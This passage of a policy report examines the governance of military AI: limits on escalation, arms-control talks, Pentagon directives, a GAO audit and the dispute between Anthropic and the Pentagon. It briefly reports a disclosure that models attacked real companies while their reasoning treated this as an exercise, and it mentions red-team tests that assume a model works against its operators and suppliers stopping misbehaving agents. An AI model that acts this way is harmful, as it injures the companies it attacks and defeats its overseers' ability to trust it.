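Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that nobody should use a wargame run by language models to inform plans or crisis decisions without a safety case that others can audit. One of his concerns is that when a model also decides the results of each move, its wording determines what becomes true in the game. He would use such games to expose faults in AI advisers. The experiments support that use, because games, like other simulations, are better at revealing faults than at ruling them out. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with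 LLMs* (2026) similarly treats experiments with models as a source of hypotheses, not a substitute for historical research or studies of people.

### Measures that could stop the spiral

One proposal is to require a human decision at stated thresholds, such as firing on a crewed ship or crossing a border. In the strait, a rule against shooting down an aircraft without approval would have stopped the exchange at 10 seconds. However, the person deciding may have only seconds and may see only the software's output. An opponent who learns the threshold can also act just below it.

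Limits on automatic responses work even when nobody has time to decide how to respond. If both sides agreed never to make a response stronger than the provocation, *a* and *b* would be at most 1 and the automatic exchange could not grow. But they would have to agree on whether jamming is stronger than a radar lock, and a misread sensor could still make a provocation look bigger than it was.

One side can also set a limit alone. If A's software stops after two exchanges and waits for a person, the incident in the earlier example reaches about five times its starting size instead of 58 times. B's software may not stop, but A can reduce this risk by applying the limit only to attacks on ships, aircraft and bases, and exempting defence against incoming missiles, so that its ships can still protect themselves while they wait.

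Keeping AI away from nuclear command has the widest support. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons. These commitments do not necessarily cover the warnings and advice that lead to those decisions. AI in conventional forces can also create a nuclear crisis, for example by targeting a satellite that the enemy relies on for missile warning. CSET recommends leaving questions such as an opponent's intentions to human judgement and considering whether to exclude AI from some areas altogether.

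Direct contact between militaries can correct false accounts. A telephone call takes minutes, so it could not have prevented what happened in the first 18 seconds in the strait, but it could have reached the commanders before they asked permission to strike. A call helps only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined one from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

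Prompt notice of accidents helps for the same reason. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile that landed in Pakistan. India publicly admitted the mistake two days later, and Pakistan did not retaliate. No AI was involved and nobody died, but the case shows that a nuclear-armed rival can accept such an explanation. Two days could be too long in a crisis. A government may also hesitate to admit a fault an enemy could exploit, and an attacker could falsely claim an accident to delay the response. A claim of an accident is more believable if the country also does something an attacker would avoid, such as pulling back its ships.

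Shared testing standards would address the cause more directly, but compliance would be hard to verify. Satellite images can be used to count missile silos, but not to tell which version of a program a ship is running, and a navy could install a different version the day after an inspection. Detailed inspection would also show an enemy how to defeat the software. CSET suggests that the United States explain its own safeguards, work with other countries on technical safeguards, and refrain from attacking AI systems where the risk of escalation is high. That restraint is also difficult to verify, because spying on a system and preparing to sabotage it can begin with the same break-in.

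Rules about behaviour are easier to check than rules about software. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for how their ships and aircraft should act near each other, including a ban on simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. A modern version could specify what a drone will do if it loses its radio link, such as turning away from the nearest foreign ship. Each side could then watch whether the other's drones did so, without seeing any code. Such an agreement wouldn't guarantee the same behaviour in war, but it would have removed one of the misunderstandings in the strait.

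### Where international talks stand

The third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 countries present signed its legally non-binding declaration, which affirms human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and calls for testing and risk assessment. The United States and China did not sign, which suggests that even voluntary commitments are now difficult for the two countries whose systems are most likely to meet in a major crisis.

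Talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. In November 2026 its members agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons, but they did not decide whether the rules will be legally binding.

The convention's 128 parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from the United States and Russia. During the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*), but the convention works by consensus, so a few determined members can block a decision.

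Even a binding treaty on autonomous weapons might cover only part of the problem. In the strait, it would probably apply to the automatic shot, but perhaps not to the jamming, the launch of unarmed drones or the software that advised the commanders. Two rivals could agree on rules for these without waiting for the other 126 parties, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for their navies in 1972.

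## Who is asked to do what, and what has been done

Each government can change how its own forces build, buy and use AI without the consent of other governments, which a treaty would need. American researchers have advised their government on this since at least 2018. The Department of Defense has adopted much of that advice as policy but has been slower to provide the staff to carry it out.

### Five sets of recommendations

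Eckersley, CNAS, Arnold and Toner, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways all made recommendations in their papers. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body that Congress set up in 2018, made a longer list. Its *Key Considerations for Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* advised defence and intelligence agencies on managing an AI system from design to use in the field. The table gives each source's main request to each group.

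| Addressee | Eckersley | Security commission | Arnold and Toner | CNAS | Rosen and Anderson-Samways |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Make systems more predictable and share the research | Keep records of data, design and changes | Share reports of accidents and near misses | Let outsiders verify claims about training | Supply readable reasoning and declare its limits |
| Buyers | Start outside the kill chain | Assess risks before choosing AI | – | Use at least two independent developers | Set one standard for the whole department |
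| Testers | – | Test people and software together, and use red teams | Develop standards and expand testing capacity | Run exercises that assume the model is working against its operators | Build ranges that imitate military operations |
| Commanders | Keep machine learning out of target selection for now | Define which tasks people keep | – | – | Review every AI-generated target and name one accountable person |
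| Legislators and senior officials | Negotiate agreements to prevent accidental escalation | Appoint a senior official for responsible AI in each agency | Fund safety research and work with other countries | Fund alignment research that companies neglect | Extend Directive 3000.09 to decision support |

All five want better evidence that AI is safe before people depend on it, whether from research, tests or records of how developers built it. They differ most over targeting. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, writing eight years after Eckersley's advice and with Maven in daily use, accept that software will recommend targets. They want a person to review each target at every stage of the process, and a named individual in the chain of command to be accountable for each engagement. They also want lawyers to review the software as they review weapons.

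Taken literally, this would limit a campaign to as many targets as its reviewers have time to check. Rosen and Anderson-Samways do not discuss that choice.

Arnold and Toner's request for accident reports conflicts with military secrecy. A report on the glare or painted pattern that fooled a targeting system would help other users of the software, but an enemy could also learn from it what to try. A ministry could share the details with allies and publish only the type of failure, such as the out-of-date target record at Minab.

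Few of the recommendations name a responsible office or a budget. CNAS is the most specific. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main body for evaluating leading models, to add alignment to its work, and it names three federal agencies that should fund research. It argues that public money is necessary because AI companies are competing for market share and struggle to divert staff and computing power to problems that may arise later. It also suggests giving outside experts security clearances in advance so the government can call on them in a crisis. Rosen and Anderson-Samways name the directive they want to change, but not the office that should write the buying standard or run the training courses they propose. Neither of these 2026 papers gives a funding figure for any proposal.

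### American rules since 2012

The department's rules on autonomous weapons are older than any of this advice. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. Under the 2023 version, weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before units receive them. The directive does not ban any kind of weapon outright. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the department has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the reviews, so outsiders can't easily judge how strict the reviews are.

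The directive does not cover software that only recommends targets. Rosen and Anderson-Samways attribute this gap to a mistaken assumption that such software preserves human judgement because a person still makes the decision. The directive may require a senior review for a drone that picks out one truck by itself, but not for a program that recommends 1,000 trucks to a hurried officer.

Closing this gap would require carefully defining which software the directive covers. If it covered all software that analyses intelligence, a unit might need senior approval for a tool that searches documents. A narrower rule could cover programs that nominate or rank targets or estimate civilian harm, because a decision to kill may depend directly on their output.

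For AI in general, the department relies on softer policies. In February 2020 the defence secretary adopted five ethical principles: AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. A reliable system must have explicit, well-defined uses, and developers must test it for them. A governable system must allow people to switch it off if it behaves in ways they did not intend. The requirement for well-defined uses suits an image recogniser better than a chatbot, because nobody can list everything staff will ask a chatbot to do.

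In May 2021 the deputy secretary added six priorities, called tenets, which include oversight, trust and staff training. A 2022 plan known as the Pathway divided the work into 64 "lines of effort". According to GAO's October 2026 audit, *Actions and Opportunities to Implement Responsible Use in DOD*, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) writes the guidance, while the armed services and agencies carry it out and find the staff and resources themselves. The CDAO also leads the department's adoption of AI, so it must both promote the technology and restrain it. Its head reported to the deputy secretary until August 2025 and now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering.

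Hegseth's January 2026 strategy put speed first. It required the department to adopt leading models within 30 days of their release and left the details of how to do so to later guidance. It also created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive requirements for testing, contracting and hiring unless they are set by statute. Kane and Chaudhry think many of the old barriers deserved to be removed. But they report that the department missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects and has not commented on their status.

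Because the board cannot waive a statute, safeguards that Congress has written into law are harder to remove than the principles, the tenets or the Pathway. The defence authorisation act for 2026, the annual law that sets defence policy, contains three relevant sections, which CNAS summarises:

- Section 1533 requires the department to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models.
- Section 1535 requires a senior committee to develop policy for governing advanced AI.
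- Section 6603 requires the intelligence agencies to set testing standards that apply before they acquire a model, including commercial models for classified networks.

The framework under section 1533 will take time to develop, but the 30-day rule already applies, so Rosen and Anderson-Samways want extra money for testing in the meantime.

President Trump issued further orders on 5 June 2026 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced a Biden administration memorandum. The new policy has four "pillars": adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Under assurance, AI must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The definition of robustness is demanding because it includes maintaining performance outside the conditions a system was intended for.

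Trump gave the defence secretary and the intelligence chiefs 120 days to submit standard testing methods and a joint strategy for managing AI risks. He also called for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. Kane and Chaudhry complain that he named no office responsible for assurance and directed no funding to it. They are right about the funding but only partly right about the office, because Trump said who must write the testing methods but not who must run the tests, which will take far more people.

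In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, dismisses the memorandum's promises on privacy and constitutional rights as "lip service".

The same memorandum gave Hegseth 90 days, until early September, to update Directive 3000.09 and told him to review it every year. Three months after the deadline, no new version appears to be public. Trump's order did not require him to extend the directive to decision support. Noah Tan argues in Just Security that the directive's definitions need updating but not replacing (*The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, 2026). He considers the lack of an agreed meaning for "autonomous weapons" a critical gap.

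### What auditors found in October 2026

GAO published its audit on 14 October 2026 after two years of work. It found that a 2023 memo had authorised ten posts in the CDAO's Responsible AI Division, including one for an ethicist, and that the division had filled three by February 2026. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by then. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) adds that officials thought the true number was probably higher and that the division was unlikely to fill its vacancies while the CDAO was restructuring.

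The Responsible AI Working Council, where different parts of the department are supposed to solve shared problems, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed other work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four parts of the department told the auditors that they had run into problems during the gap that the council could have helped with. The Air Force, for instance, was setting up its own oversight system and struggled to find out what others had done. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an article on a site that covers AI, the council still has no charter, and GAO warned that it could lapse again. By April 2026, nearly four years after the Pathway appeared, 29 of its 64 lines of effort were unfinished.

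GAO also surveyed ten services, agencies and commands, and asked each about one AI project. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

| Subject | Answers about the ten projects |
|---|---|
| Risks in operational use | Six teams had identified some, four had not |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | Seven expected it, three did not know |
| Project requirements | Four respondents said none matched the tenets |

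The six teams that found risks may have been more careful than the others, since every project of this kind carries some risk. The three "don't know" answers are more worrying, because a team that plans to monitor a system has to arrange for logs and staff before units start using it. Two written comments describe obstacles that money alone won't remove. A Marine Corps respondent said the department's Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, and an Air Force respondent said suppliers revealed too little about their data and algorithms. Both problems will grow as the department puts commercial models on secret networks.

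The survey is too small to show how common these problems are, as GAO warned. Even if the ten projects were a random sample, a result of four out of ten would be consistent with a true share of anywhere from about 12% to 74%, and each organisation reported on only one project. Some projects were at an early stage. Respondents answered between June and August 2025, before Hegseth's strategy, so their answers can't show whether it made things better or worse. The audit mostly measured whether people had followed a process, and it did not link any system failure to an empty post or a missed meeting.

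Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, noted that the tenets are not rules: "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day" (NPR, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). A team that ignored them may not have broken any regulation.

GAO recommended that the CDAO write a charter for the council and address the division's staff shortage. The department agreed with both recommendations. By 22 October it had carried out neither, and it did not answer NPR's question about when it would. A charter would take little effort, but the promise to address the staff shortage is harder to believe, given what the CDAO's own officials had said about the vacancies.

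In an earlier audit, GAO recommended that the CDAO set a timeline for defining and identifying the department's AI workforce. The department partly agreed. In August 2024 it said that it planned to label the relevant jobs by September 2026 and that it needed more money. A year later it had given GAO no further information. GAO cannot compel the department to act, so in its October audit it suggests that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out the earlier recommendations on AI.

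### Anthropic, the department and limits on use

While these policies were changing, the department and one of its main suppliers fell out over who may limit what a model does. Anthropic's terms prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws on a later court opinion to reconstruct what happened:

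- In January 2026, Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts.
- On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February.
- On 3 March he formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply-chain risk.
- On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

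In a public statement on the day of the refusal, Amodei argued that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person involved, though he accepted that autonomous weapons might one day be necessary. Anthropic later disclosed that its own models had attacked real companies while their reasoning described the situation as an exercise, which supports his premise. The reliability argument does not apply to surveillance, where the objection concerns rights and would remain even if a model monitored citizens with perfect accuracy.

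The government argues that suppliers should not be able to forbid lawful military uses of their AI. Voters choose a president, who directs the armed forces through civilian and military leaders, and commanders answer for what they do. A supplier is outside this chain of command and cannot see the intelligence behind an operation. If it could forbid a lawful use, officers might lose a tool in the middle of a battle. In his June memorandum, Trump told agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on. Analysts at the Council on Foreign Relations link this order to the Anthropic dispute, according to a summary by Fudan University in Shanghai. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. They can grant exceptions for up to a year.

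The law determines which uses are permitted, but a permitted use can still be dangerous if the model is not good enough for it. An aircraft manufacturer states the greatest load a wing can bear, and nobody thinks this usurps the air force's authority. A commander who exceeds the limit in an emergency does so knowingly. An AI company could similarly state the conditions in which it has tested a model and the failures it has seen, and leave the decision to the commander. This would address much of Amodei's concern about reliability if commanders took the warnings seriously, but it would not satisfy a company that objects to a use on principle.

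Trump's order could improve safety in some ways and reduce it in others. It bars companies from materially changing a system without the government's knowledge and approval, which would help testers know when their evidence is out of date. But some suppliers monitor their models remotely and stop an agent that misbehaves. A contract that removes a supplier's power to disable a model could also remove this safeguard, unless the department takes over the monitoring.

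The dispute over autonomous weapons also did not cover the most important use of Claude at the time. The war with Iran began two days after Anthropic's refusal, and Claude was helping to rank targets. People approved the strikes, so this was decision support, which fell outside Directive 3000.09 and apparently outside Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare.

Other companies reached agreements. OpenAI's, published on 28 February, accepted all lawful uses but ruled out letting its models independently direct autonomous weapons where law or the department's policy requires human control. Such limits depend heavily on what the policy requires, which makes the overdue update of Directive 3000.09 more important. In May, after the dispute, the department went from one authorised supplier to eight on its most highly classified networks, which partly meets CNAS's advice to use several developers.

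Anthropic went to court, but on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the department, ABC News reported in *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The majority found that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk under a 2018 law on government purchasing. The judges were deciding what that law allows, so the ruling does not settle whether Claude is reliable enough for any particular weapon.

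The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, fears that the D.C. Circuit's Anthropic decision widens the range of conduct that can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors unsure where they stand (CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026)). A company worried about being excluded might hesitate to tell the department what its model should not be used for, which a careful buyer would want to know.

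On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The company argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with a decision by a federal court in California on a parallel designation (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The petition was still pending when he wrote on 20 November, so the department's exclusion of Claude stands for now.

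### Britain, NATO and China

Britain's Ministry of Defence issued its main rules, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. They apply to AI throughout the ministry, including programs that recommend targets and weapons that select their own. The main parts of the ministry must appoint senior officers responsible for AI, and project teams must assess ethical risks and refer the most serious ones upwards. The rules therefore avoid the gap in the American directive and give the work to identifiable people. The Pathway also assigned every task to an office, but almost half of its tasks were unfinished four years later. Britain's rules are only two years old, and their effect will depend on whether the responsible officers have enough staff and can stop a project.

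NATO adopted six principles in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. They closely resemble the American principles of 2020. Member states apply them through their own rules, so a system could pass a thorough review in one country and a superficial one in another. This matters more now that allies share software. NATO bought a version of Maven for its own command in 2025, and Poland bought one later. If one member finds a fault, the others need to hear about it, and Arnold and Toner recommended this kind of exchange.

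China's armed forces are looking to use large language models across their command and intelligence systems, according to CNAS. But Sam Bresnick of CSET, who studied Chinese-language journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), found that Chinese specialists worried about poor data, vulnerable networks, inadequate testing and whether commanders could trust AI's output. Many of these worries are the same as American ones.

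These journal articles predate current models, and they show only what specialists were willing to publish, not what commanders have decided. Still, they cast some doubt on Trump's claim in his June memorandum that America's competitors use military AI with little regard for human oversight. A Chinese commander has his own reasons to avoid software that misidentifies ships or that an enemy can deceive. Those reasons would not necessarily make him careful about civilians, and he may want reliable weapons and still want them quickly.
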